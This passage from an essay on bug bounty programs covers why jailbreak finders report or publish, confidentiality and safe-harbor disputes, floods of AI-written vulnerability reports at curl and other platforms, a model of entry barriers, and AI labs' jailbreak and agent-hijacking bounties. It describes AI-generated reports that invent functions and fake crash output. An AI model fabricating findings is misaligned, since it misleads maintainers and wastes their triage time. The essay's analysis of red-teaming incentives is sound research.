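People who look for jailbreaks seem to care even less about money. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They began with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one for more names. The participants included professional security testers, academics, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

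Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Those who mentioned money mostly meant a salary, either from a company they already did this work for or from one they hoped would hire them. Many also enjoyed the social credit. One had posted a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw.

Several participants had aims that required publishing their results, and a private report to the developer would not achieve them, however much the developer paid. One wanted to convince the public that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Another, a former improvisational comedian, treated posting the result and answering the audience as part of the game. A third wanted to warn programmers about an attack with no known fix, so that they would not build applications that depended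 on a fix.

Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time, so few participants could have faced a choice between accepting a lab's offer and posting publicly. Most estimated that an attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon. People who spend weeks on a well-defended model may care more about pay.

In later interviews, reported in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), participants who study these attacks said that one of their reasons was to improve the models afterwards. One said, "We really care about fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming." A developer that pays for a jailbreak but doesn't fix it will disappoint people with this motive.

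Prominent jailbreakers have said more in public about their principles than about specific offers they turned down. The best-known is Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic disputes Pliny's claim to have bypassed Fable 5, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny and John V, who lead a hacker collective called BT6, discussed their experience with Anthropic's jailbreak challenge and argued for radical transparency and open data. Someone who holds that view objects to a program's secrecy and possibly to the safeguards themselves. The developer could address the objection to secrecy by publishing more, but paying more would not address either objection.

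### The argument over confidentiality agreements

Open-source maintainers surveyed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) ranked private disclosure as the greatest benefit of bounties. Some explained that it gave them time to write a patch before telling users to upgrade. Eight interviewees in the same study also favoured openness once the patch was out, because it builds trust.

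The disagreement is largely about how long finders should wait before publishing. Jailbreaks make it harder to settle, because a developer that can never fully fix a jailbreak can always argue that it is too early to publish.

Telang and Hydari (2025) argue in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs* that secrecy can delay patches and leave users unaware of the risks. The pseudonymous blogger binreaper (2026), who compared the rules of five bounty platforms, complains in *The Disclosure Gap* that most platforms forbid finders to disclose a flaw even if the company never fixes it. Schneier (2025) holds in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* that private reporting remains a good idea only while public disclosure is a credible threat. A permanent confidentiality agreement removes that threat.

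A reader commenting on Schneier's post added that when finders can't discuss their reports, someone whose report is closed as a duplicate can't learn whether the program treats everyone that way. Bounty programs rely on reputation to reassure finders, who must reveal a flaw before being paid for it. If confidentiality hides unfair decisions, finders can't tell honest programs from dishonest ones and have reason to distrust both.

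Limits on publication ranked low among the difficulties in Akgul and colleagues' survey. This is fairly strong evidence about ordinary bounty hunters, because the survey team recruited heavily among people who had recently published a report, who should therefore care about publishing. It is much weaker evidence about people who refuse to work under such limits, since they are less likely to hunt bounties at all.

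The same finders did value other people's reports. Eighteen interviewees learned from reading them, and ten used them to judge how a program behaves. A single program can keep its reports secret with little harm to itself and still benefit from finders who learned from other programs' reports. If most programs kept their reports secret, new finders would have much less to learn from.

The reporting condition can include what a finder gives up by agreeing to confidentiality. Suppose a finder expects $20,000 worth of job offers and attention from publishing a jailbreak. A program offers $25,000 with a 60 percent chance of acceptance, and writing the report costs $2,000 in time. Under a permanent confidentiality agreement, reporting is worth $13,000 on average, so the finder publishes. If the program allows publication after a delay, and the finder still expects $15,000 of the benefit by then,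 reporting is worth $28,000. With permanent confidentiality, the program would have to offer about $37,000 to make reporting worth more than publishing. A finder whose aim is to warn the public may not accept permanent confidentiality at any price.

### Safe harbor and shared disclosure

Fear of losing an account or being sued can also stop finders from reporting a flaw to its developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and co-authors (2024) drew on their own experience and that of colleagues who test AI systems. They reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Besides losing the subscription, a suspended researcher may be unable to continue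 other work that depends on the same account.

According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond to the threat of suspension by choosing milder problems or by sharing their most sensitive results only with close contacts. If that is common, the threat suppresses the most serious findings first. But their evidence comes from informal discussions, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people whom legal uncertainty deterred entirely.

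They propose that developers make two commitments:

- A legal safe harbor: the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and it is not the sole judge of good faith.
- A technical safe harbor: the company tries not to suspend accounts for such research, offers a transparent appeal and reinstates researchers whom it penalised wrongly.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance and issue them access keys, and would be responsible for any misuse of those keys.

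In Zhou and Hui's model, a safe harbor broad enough to cover people who misuse flaws makes attacks less risky. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on how the person behaved, judged afterwards, so a malicious user would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. Judging behaviour afterwards works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine months of conduct, while a company that sees an account extracting weapons instructions has to decide quickly whether to block it. Vetting researchers in advance helps with that decision, but it favours people with institutional connections over talented hobbyists. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

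Finders evidently care about legal protection. Six of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees would not consider a program without a safe harbor. Legal threats may have come near the bottom of the list of difficulties because people who worry about being sued had already avoided the programs likely to sue them.

Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope still ambiguous. HackerOne's program records now include a field for an AI safe harbor as well as the standard one. In the record for an Anthropic disclosure program that has since closed to new reports, the standard field is "true" and the AI field is empty, but that may be only because nobody filled it in. Other vendors seem to cover less, since few of the policies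 that Piao and colleagues read mention jailbreaks at all.

A 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, went further and proposed standard reports for AI flaws, broad disclosure programs with a safe harbor, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. Sharing matters because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. A finder who reports it to one company under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn the others, and reporting to each separately adds paperwork. A shared system would reduce both problems, but it would also give more people access to dangerous methods, so developers would have to trust each other's security.

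### Nightmare Eclipse and Microsoft

In April 2026, a finder using the pseudonym Nightmare Eclipse began publishing unpatched Windows flaws with working attack code in a dispute with Microsoft, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases 'never justifiable' as researcher threatens to drop more*. By 28 May the finder had published six flaws, and attackers were already using three of them, as Lyons (2026) reported in *Microsoft 0-day feud escalates as researcher threatens another exploit dump*. The finder felt "humiliated" by Microsoft and threatened another large release, apparently for 14 July.

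The finder claimed to have reported the flaws to Microsoft before publishing them (Simpson, 2026, *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*), but Microsoft complained that it had received no advance notice (heise online, *Too many zero-days*). The finder also said that Microsoft had revoked the account they used to report flaws (The Next Web, *Microsoft threatened a security researcher with criminal prosecution*).

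On 27 May Microsoft condemned the releases and invoked its Digital Crimes Unit, which many people in the field read as a threat to prosecute. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) described concern that the threat would discourage other finders from reporting to Microsoft. A few days later the company said it did not intend to pursue security researchers, only people who break the law or cause real harm through malicious activity.

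By publishing the flaws, the finder gave up most of what a secret buyer might have paid for them. Unless the threats were a way of bargaining, the finder seems to have wanted redress or revenge, and a larger reward at that stage might not have changed the outcome. A fair hearing earlier might have changed it, if the finder's account is right. If Microsoft's account is right, the flaws never reached its reporting system, so its bounty records would have contained no sign that someone was holding them.

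### The finders who don't answer

People who sell flaws have little reason to tell a researcher that they do, so surveys can undercount them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 finders sell to brokers, and a survey sent to all 1,000 gets answers from 2 percent of the sellers and 20 percent of the others. Only one of the 191 responses will come from a seller, so sellers will make up about half a percent of the sample instead of 5 percent. The one who answers may not admit to selling. Inie and colleagues thought participants were unlikely to openly disclose anything illegal, and they had set out to study people who share their jailbreaks in public.

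The surveys also include few people with the most valuable skills. Of the 115 finders who gave their yearly bounty income in Akgul and colleagues' rating survey, 90 earned less than about $30,000 and only 12 earned $75,000 or more. The rankings therefore mostly describe part-time finders. A developer worried that a universal jailbreak will go unreported needs to know what motivates the much smaller group with those skills, whose priorities could be quite different.

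Even honest answers may not predict what finders do. Finders can sincerely rank money first and still report about as many flaws after rewards rise, because the old reward was already enough or because they can't find any more. Principles are also easier to state when following them means giving up little. Four of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees said they would report a flaw whether or not they were paid, but an interview can't test how many would still do so after a broker had offered them $1 million.

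## AI-written reports and the barriers raised against them

Slow replies ranked first among the difficulties in Akgul and colleagues' survey, and AI-written reports have since made them harder to avoid. A language model can write a convincing report in minutes, but according to Daniel Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), checking it can take hours or days. Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations.

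Suppose a triage team can check 20 reports a week and receives 15, of which three are valid. If 50 more reports then arrive each week, all worthless, the backlog grows by 45 a week. After three weeks, a new report has 135 others ahead of it and waits almost seven weeks, however serious the flaw. The share of incoming reports that are valid falls from one in five to about one in 22. Anyone who expects such a wait has less reason to report, even if the bounty hasn't changed.

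Bug bounty programs were rejecting most reports long before people began using AI to write them. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 (19 percent) of the 7,091 submissions to the program it opened to the public in December 2017. AI first changed the number of reports that programs received, and later changed the quality of those reports.

### From worthless reports to valid ones at curl

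In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg considered ending curl's bounty. He expected this to put off some highly skilled finders and doubted it would stop the flood of worthless reports, because many of the people sending them seemed to believe they were helping. Milder measures had little effect. According to the Linux news site LWN, a form that asked finders to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People whom curl banned could open a new account the next day.

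Some of the reports were fabricated. One described a function that did not exist and included made-up debugging output from a crash that never happened. In early 2026, according to Bugcrowd, curl received 20 submissions, none of which identified a real vulnerability. It stopped paying for reports at the end of January. Similar tools were already useful to people who checked their output. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

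Reports kept arriving in large numbers after curl stopped paying for them, but their quality improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that from March they came in at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16 percent described a real vulnerability, roughly the same share as in 2024. On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, which would have been two months' worth in 2024 (Stenberg's newsletter of 18 May 2026). By October, every recent report involved AI to some extent. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg declined to call them slop because they were typically accurate.

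Five in six reports still did not describe a vulnerability, although more of them than before described another kind of bug. The hard part of triage is now deciding whether a real bug endangers anyone. In November 2026, Anthropic scanned curl's code at the project's request and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

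Duplicates have also increased because several people run the same tools on the same code. When curl announces a fix, many reporters immediately use AI to search for similar mistakes in nearby code.

It is hard to tell whether curl lost the skilled finders Stenberg worried about. The project's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Anthropic also reported a high-severity flaw that autumn without a bounty. But AI tools improved during the same months, so there is no way to know what else a bounty would have brought in. Curl's experience does show that a project that pays nothing can still receive more reports than it can comfortably handle.

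By October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day and its maintainers felt close to their limit. So from 26 October, it asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. The change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, but it spreads the work without excluding any finder. Stenberg thought finders were unlikely to post a severe flaw publicly by mistake, because they almost never understate a problem.

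### New rules at other programs

In March 2026, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334 percent in three weeks. Some press reports described this as a fourfold rise in submissions, but a queue can quadruple after a much smaller rise if triage falls behind. Bugcrowd traced the reports to three groups:

- security firms that sent vague reports from several accounts and used the triage decisions to train their own AI systems
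- newcomers who did not check what their AI tools produced
- automated pipelines that submitted near-identical reports in bulk

Bugcrowd began banning accounts for mass submission and reviewing any account with ten invalid reports in a row, a review that could lead to a 30-day suspension. In May, according to a later Bugcrowd post, it also began requiring anyone reporting to its managed bounty programs to verify their identity, and it limited how many reports accounts with poor records could have in triage at once.

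The volunteers behind Node.js, software that runs JavaScript on servers, received over 30 security reports between 15 December and 15 January. They usually got six or seven a month, according to Briefly's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. They responded by requiring finders to have a Signal, HackerOne's score for how a person's past reports turned out, of at least 1.0 (Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026)). Newcomers could still submit a few reports at first, but from 19 February people without a score had to contact the security team through a chat service instead.

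Node.js later stopped paying bounties for a different reason. Its money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run by HackerOne, which paused payouts. The fund had paid out over $1.5 million since 2012, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). HackerOne said it paused them because open-source projects could no longer fix flaws as fast as people found them. Filtering out worthless reports would not solve that problem.

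Google first asked for stronger proof from people reporting flaws to its open-source bug bounty program. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in that program because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still accepts reports about the program's supply chain (the systems it uses to build and distribute code), and its other bounties remain open (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It promised an update in early 2027.

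Three weeks later, Stenberg wrote that worthless reports to curl were practically gone. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a program that counts only vulnerabilities as valid would also reject the vast majority of curl's reports. Google also offered up to $31,337 while curl paid nothing, so Google's program may have attracted more people who submitted reports on the chance of a reward.

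GitHub, which hosts code for over 180 million developers, kept its program open but made it more selective. In May, GitHub began to require a working demonstration of each flaw and replaced cash with merchandise for reports that led to minor improvements. In July, GitHub (2026) added a permanent invited tier, called VIP, with much higher rewards:

| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
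| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub has cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least 50 percent and moved its top rewards to a VIP tier, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A finder qualifies for VIP with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. HackerOne also limits newcomers to four reports until their Signal is high enough.

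The two tiers partly solve the problem of a flat bounty, since GitHub can pay proven finders more without paying everybody more. Fixed amounts also make the payment easier to predict. But a newcomer who finds a critical flaw gets a third of what a VIP would, and may do better to delay reporting it. Suppose a newcomer has found one critical flaw and seven low-severity ones. Reporting the critical flaw first earns $10,000, plus $7,000 for the others at VIP rates. Reporting the seven low-severity flaws first earns $1,750, but the critical one then earns at least $30,000. If GitHub admits people as soon as they qualify and pays no bonus, holding back the critical flaw earns at least $14,750 more.

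### Whom each barrier burdens

Haruki Oyama, Masato Kamba and Koshi Ota reviewed such rules across the industry in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026). Several of their examples come from platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency software.

| Barrier | Example | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the finder's stake if a report is spam, and refunds it if an honest report fails | People short of money or without ordinary banking |
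| Submission cap | Immunefi allows new accounts one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment | Newcomers with several findings |
| Proof of concept | GitHub requires a working demonstration | Everyone, especially finders of flaws that are hard or illegal to exploit |
| Identity check | Bugcrowd requires one for managed bounties | People who work under a pseudonym or live in an excluded country |
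| Reputation score | Node.js requires a Signal of 1.0 | Newcomers, including experts from other fields |

A deposit costs careful finders little if the platform judges reports fairly. With a $50 deposit per report, a pipeline that files 1,000 reports and has 990 classed as spam loses $49,500. Someone who files ten careful reports, each with a 2 percent chance of being classed as spam, loses $10 on average. Careful finders still need the cash up front and have to trust the platform's definition of spam.

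A daily cap hardly matters to someone who has found one severe flaw. Because people can evade the cap by opening more accounts, Bugcrowd also checks identities, mainly to prevent this. The company says people who validate their work "will not be affected", but the identity check applies to them too. Someone who has found a valuable flaw and strongly wants to stay anonymous may prefer a buyer who asks fewer questions.

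Requiring proof that a flaw can be exploited can exclude reports of serious flaws. The security firm GitGuardian reported private keys that had leaked onto the internet, and triagers closed the reports without payment because it had not shown that the keys could be exploited. Showing this would have meant attacking a live system. For flaws in ordinary code, AI has made proof much easier to produce. Stenberg says that a good reproducer, code that triggers the flaw on demand, used to be a complicated part of the work and now takes "just a prompt or two". Requiring a reproducer is therefore a weaker test of a finder's skill than it used to be, but it still exposes a fabricated crash when somebody runs the code.

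### A model of barriers

Oyama and colleagues ask whether barriers benefit the developers they are meant to protect. They start with a version of Gal-Or and colleagues' model of a race between experts and attackers, in which everyone's effort depends on how hard the others search. They add a participation cost for experts and a triage cost for the developer.

The developer first posts a bounty. Experts look at the bounty and the barrier, and keep joining until one more would no longer gain by it. This gives the entry condition:

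*K* × *P* × (*b* + *r*) − cost of effort = *f*

The left side is an expert's expected profit in the original race, where *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains, *P* is the chance of finding it first, *b* is the bounty and *r* is reputation. The new term, *f*, is what an expert gives up to get past the barrier, in time, money or privacy. If *f* rises, taking part is no longer worthwhile, so some experts leave. Each departure improves the odds for those who stay, until the two sides of the equation balance again. Attackers don't file reports, so *f* has no direct effect on them.

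Experts and attackers then choose how hard to search. The developer's total cost is

*K* × *A* × *L* + *K* × *E* × *b* + *β* × total expert effort

*A* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw first, *E* is the chance that an expert does, and *L* is the loss from an attack. The first term is the expected damage, the second is the expected bounty bill and the third is the triage bill. The model has no separate variable for the number of reports, which is assumed to rise in proportion to the experts' total effort. The triage burden, *β*, combines the number of reports per unit of effort with the cost of checking each one.

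The main example has ten attackers, a 50% chance that a severe flaw is present, a loss of 30 units from an attack and a bounty of 20.46. The barrier raises *f* from 0.1285 to 0.175, and the developer leaves its bounty unchanged. The figures below are from the paper or follow from its equations.

| | Before the barrier | After |
|---|---|---|
| Experts taking part | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
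| Total expert effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Chance that a given expert is first | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Chance that any expert is first | 44% | 20% |
| Chance that an attacker is first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected damage | 8.65 | 12.21 |
| Expected bounties | 4.45 | 2.07 |
| Triage bill | 9.25 × *β* | 3.68 × *β* |

The model inherits a formula in which the chances of being first add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

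The barrier adds 3.56 units of damage and saves 2.39 in bounties, so before triage the developer is 1.18 worse off, allowing for rounding. It also saves 5.57 × *β* in triage, so it helps the developer only when *β* is above about 0.21. At a burden of *β* = 0.4, for example, the developer comes out 1.05 ahead. At 0.1, it spends 2.94 less on bounties and triage combined but suffers 3.56 more in damage, so it is worse off overall even though its budget looks healthier.

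### More success per finder, less coverage

Each remaining expert does better because there are fewer rivals, and also works harder. In this model, an expert's profit always equals the cost of their effort, and at the point of entry it must also equal *f*. When *f* rises by 36 percent, the cost of each expert's effort therefore rises by 36 percent. Cost grows with the square of effort, so each expert's effort rises by 17 percent. Total effort still falls by 60 percent because two-thirds of the experts leave.

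If a platform raised the barrier, average earnings and success rates per finder would both improve. The platform would notice the lost coverage only if it tracked total severe findings, and even then it could not tell how many of the unreported flaws attackers had found.

The threshold rises with the cost of an attack. If an attack costs the developer 10 units instead of 30, the barrier becomes worthwhile at a burden of 0.12. At 100 units, the threshold is 0.85, but the posted bounty is then too low to keep any experts once the barrier goes up, so the comparison is between an expensive program and no program. Oyama and colleagues varied the example in 13 ways and found a positive threshold every time, but in five of those cases the barrier also drove out all the experts.

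### Developers that reset their bounty

In the main example, however, a developer that adjusts its bounty after the rules change never benefits from the barrier, whatever its triage burden. The barrier makes any given number of experts more expensive to attract. If the developer wants fewer experts and fewer reports, it can lower the bounty instead, which also saves money.

With a triage burden of 0.2, the developer does best to raise its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. All 15 of the original experts would have left at the old bounty, and the increase keeps 6.3 of them. Total costs still rise from 14.56 to 14.99. The harm shrinks as the triage burden grows and disappears at about 0.30, where the best bounty no longer attracts anyone and the program in effect closes. However, a barrier can help when experts would join even without a bounty, because the developer can't reduce their number by cutting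 a bounty that is already zero.

Curl was in much the same position in 2026, when it paid nothing and still kept receiving reports. In this version of the model, barriers are useless because a developer can control the volume of reports through its bounty, but the large number of AI-written reports has weakened that control. Real developers also change their reward tables only occasionally, so many will resemble the fixed-bounty case for months at a time.

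### Missing spam and illustrative numbers

The model's most serious omission is worthless reports. Every report in it comes from a genuine expert, so the barrier can reduce triage work only by driving experts away. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of stopping spam, which is why programs adopted these rules.

If the barrier in the example also keeps out worthless reports that would have cost more than 1.18 units to check, the developer gains even when genuine reports cost nothing to triage. That is about 9 percent of the combined cost of damage and bounties before the barrier. A program whose queue has quadrupled might well be spending that much on spam, but nobody has measured this spending in a form that fits the model.

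The parameters are also illustrative. The threshold of 0.21 is not a sum of money per report, and a developer can't work out its own *β* without knowing how many reports a unit of search effort generates. The main example is unusually dangerous because attackers win most races, whereas measured exploitation rates are only a few percent of disclosed flaws. When Oyama and colleagues lowered the attackers' gain so that attackers won between 5 and 50 percent of races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. A developer with a burden of 0.2 would then benefit from the barrier that harmed it in the main example.

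The model also inherits the assumption that experts and attackers look for the same flaws. The case against barriers gets weaker the more the flaws they look for differ.

Because all the experts in the model are identical, it can show how many leave but not whether the best ones leave first, which is what matters for adverse selection. That probably depends on the barrier. A tedious identity check may drive away people with better uses for their time, while a demand for working proof may be easiest for the most skilled to meet. A reputation rule doesn't affect established experts, but it hinders an unknown person who has found one exceptional flaw.

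### The case for barriers

Bugcrowd compares the flood of AI-written reports to email spam, which became manageable once providers combined identity checks, sender reputations, rate limits and filters. No single measure would have been enough. A limit on reports per account, for example, does little if one person can have fifty accounts. The company does not want to ban AI-written reports, because detection is unreliable and some of the best finders use AI. It also keeps its unpaid disclosure programs open to people who haven't verified their identity.

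Barriers can benefit skilled finders too. If an identity check takes an hour and cuts the wait for a decision from seven weeks to one, many would accept it. The model leaves out the possibility that *f* falls for these finders when the barrier goes up. Without a barrier, a program may also close, as Google's open-source program did, which ends the experts' paid reports along with the spam.

Oyama and colleagues would prefer a filter that removes worthless reports without deterring anyone who has a real flaw. Such filters are hard to build, and their mistakes also deter honest finders. If a filter wrongly rejects 5 percent of good reports, a finder with a $20,000 flaw loses $1,000 on average. For conventional flaws, software that automatically runs each reproducer may come closest to this ideal. It would catch invented crashes with little burden on honest finders, but would let through the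 harmless but genuine bugs that now fill curl's queue.

A developer can check its own records for evidence that a barrier has helped. The barrier has paid off if it saves more on triage and bounties than the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the loss from one attack. This test assumes the worst case, in which attackers find every flaw the experts no longer report. For example, a developer that receives two fewer valid severe reports a year, and would lose $500,000 from each attack, needs to save more than $1 million a year to be sure the barrier helped. Smaller savings don't show whether it helped, because attackers may not find every unreported flaw.

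In the main example, the drop in reports becomes statistically detectable after about 13 reports, while detecting the rise in successful attacks takes about 112 attacks. Even 13 reports can take a long time to arrive for the rarest flaws. When Stenberg wrote *The pressure* (2026) in May, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. At that rate, a project would need decades to notice that a barrier had kept such reports away.

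## Terms and results of bounties run by AI labs

AI labs set their strictest entry conditions for jailbreak bounties. OpenAI accepts reports of ordinary software vulnerabilities from anyone, but people who want payment for breaking its biology safeguards must apply, pass vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic sets similar conditions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026.

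| Program | Scope | Top reward | Access and confidentiality | What a report must show | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks for biology on GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Vetted applicants under an NDA | One method that defeats a preset challenge | No count of winners in the July 2026 announcement |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company information, account abuse; no jailbreaks | $7,500 | Open to anyone | For hijacked agents, success at least 50% of the time | Six rewarded reports by mid-2026 |
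| OpenAI, security | Conventional vulnerabilities | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Open to anyone | Severity, with a bonus for a high-quality report | 417 rewarded reports by spring 2026 |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | New universal jailbreaks for biology | $35,000 | Vetted applicants under an NDA | Detailed answers to preset questions | Detailed results for two earlier tests |
| Google, AI products | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft and similar harms; no jailbreaks | $20,000 | Open to anyone | A security or abuse harm, in a product that matters to Google | About $17 million in 2025 across all its bounties |

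The biology program began as a temporary bounty covering only GPT-5.5. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI made it an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from the program's scope after 27 July and planned to tell participants about any later changes.

Most developers had nothing comparable a year earlier. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data. OpenAI had let some researchers test models early but announced no payments for it. The institute listed no program for xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

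### Flaws that no program covers

OpenAI's public safety program and Google's AI program exclude jailbreaks, but both pay for reports of ways to hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's data. Such an attack is closer to a conventional security flaw than a jailbreak is, because it has an identifiable victim.

The exclusion leaves gaps between programs. Someone who got GPT-5.6 to explain how to make a chemical weapon would not qualify for the biology bounty. OpenAI might still pay through the safety program, which considers direct paths to user harm case by case, but the program also requires "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition favours flaws with an obvious fix, which jailbreaks rarely have.

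According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI reserves its maximum reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear recommendations for fixing them, and it has discretion over every amount. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw but can't recommend a fix may therefore not receive the full reward.

The 50 percent rule for hijacked agents is less strict than OpenAI's announcement suggests, because the program's rules also accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the finder can show that the result wasn't a fluke. The Forum critique still calls the threshold far too high, since a terrorist group would need only one success to get help with a weapon. That argument is stronger for jailbreaks, which an attacker can retry in private, than for attacks on someone else's agent, where each failure might alert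 the victim. A developer that paid for single successes would also receive many reports it couldn't confirm.

A threshold also makes payment depend partly on luck. Suppose the triage team tries each attack ten times and requires five successes. An attack with a true success rate of 60 percent would fail this check about 17 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 40 percent would pass about 37 percent of the time. A finder can reduce the risk of failing by making the attack more reliable before reporting it, but the flaw stays open in the meantime.

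### Six rewarded reports

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250. That is the program's minimum, so every payment in those months must have been $250.

The critique dates the program to July 2025, which makes its count of six look very low, but OpenAI launched the program publicly on 25 March 2026. An earlier private phase could explain the difference in dates. A few days after the launch, Quinn reported two rewarded flaws, with an average payment of $500, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The critique mentions the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, which opened on 23 April, and gives its reward as $25,000, the amount before the July increase, so the count of six dates from between 23 April and that increase. The total may well have grown since.

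If all six rewards followed the public launch, the safety program paid for between two and six reports a month. OpenAI's security program rewarded 409 vulnerabilities from April 2023 to March 2026, or nearly 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The safety program therefore rewarded fewer reports a month, but the difference is smaller than the totals suggest.

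According to the critique, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. The critique also offers two other possible explanations, that too few people know about the program and that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. Saving on rewards seems a weak motive, since six payments of this size total a few thousand dollars at most. Saving staff time is more plausible, given how many worthless reports other programs receive.

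The program's terms offer further explanations. They exclude jailbreaks, which rules out a whole class of flaws. Any reports that OpenAI reroutes to its security program presumably count there instead. Finders able to look for both kinds of flaw could earn up to $100,000 for a security flaw but only up to $7,500 for a safety flaw, so the best finders may have spent their time on security.

Knowing the number of submissions would rule out some of these explanations. Six rewards from 30 submissions would suggest that hardly anyone was looking, while six from 3,000 would mean that many people tried but either found little or had good reports rejected in triage. An outsider would have to regrade a sample of the rejected reports to tell which, but OpenAI doesn't publish what it has accepted or rejected, or why.

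### OpenAI's raise for security flaws

OpenAI raised its rewards for conventional vulnerabilities on 2 November 2026. In a statement that Targeted News Service carried, the company wanted outsiders to pursue vulnerabilities "that our testing may have missed". Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes the new terms:

- The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.
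- A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.
- High-quality reports earn a bonus, and so does membership of the higher levels of a five-tier loyalty program.
- Short campaigns for newly launched features have their own bonus pools.

OpenAI already offered a $100,000 maximum, so the raise mostly affects findings that earn less than that, for which OpenAI had been paying little. Its average security reward in the three months before the safety program's launch was $590.95, according to Quinn. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* calls the old rewards rather low compared with competitors' and cites researchers who received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. A finder deciding whether to work on ChatGPT would learn more from these typical payments than from the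 maximum.

Punto Informatico also explains how the bonuses reach $172,000. An exceptional flaw starts at $100,000. OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 if the feature is new and by 1.15 if the report is very good. In the example, a finder in a high loyalty tier then receives $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

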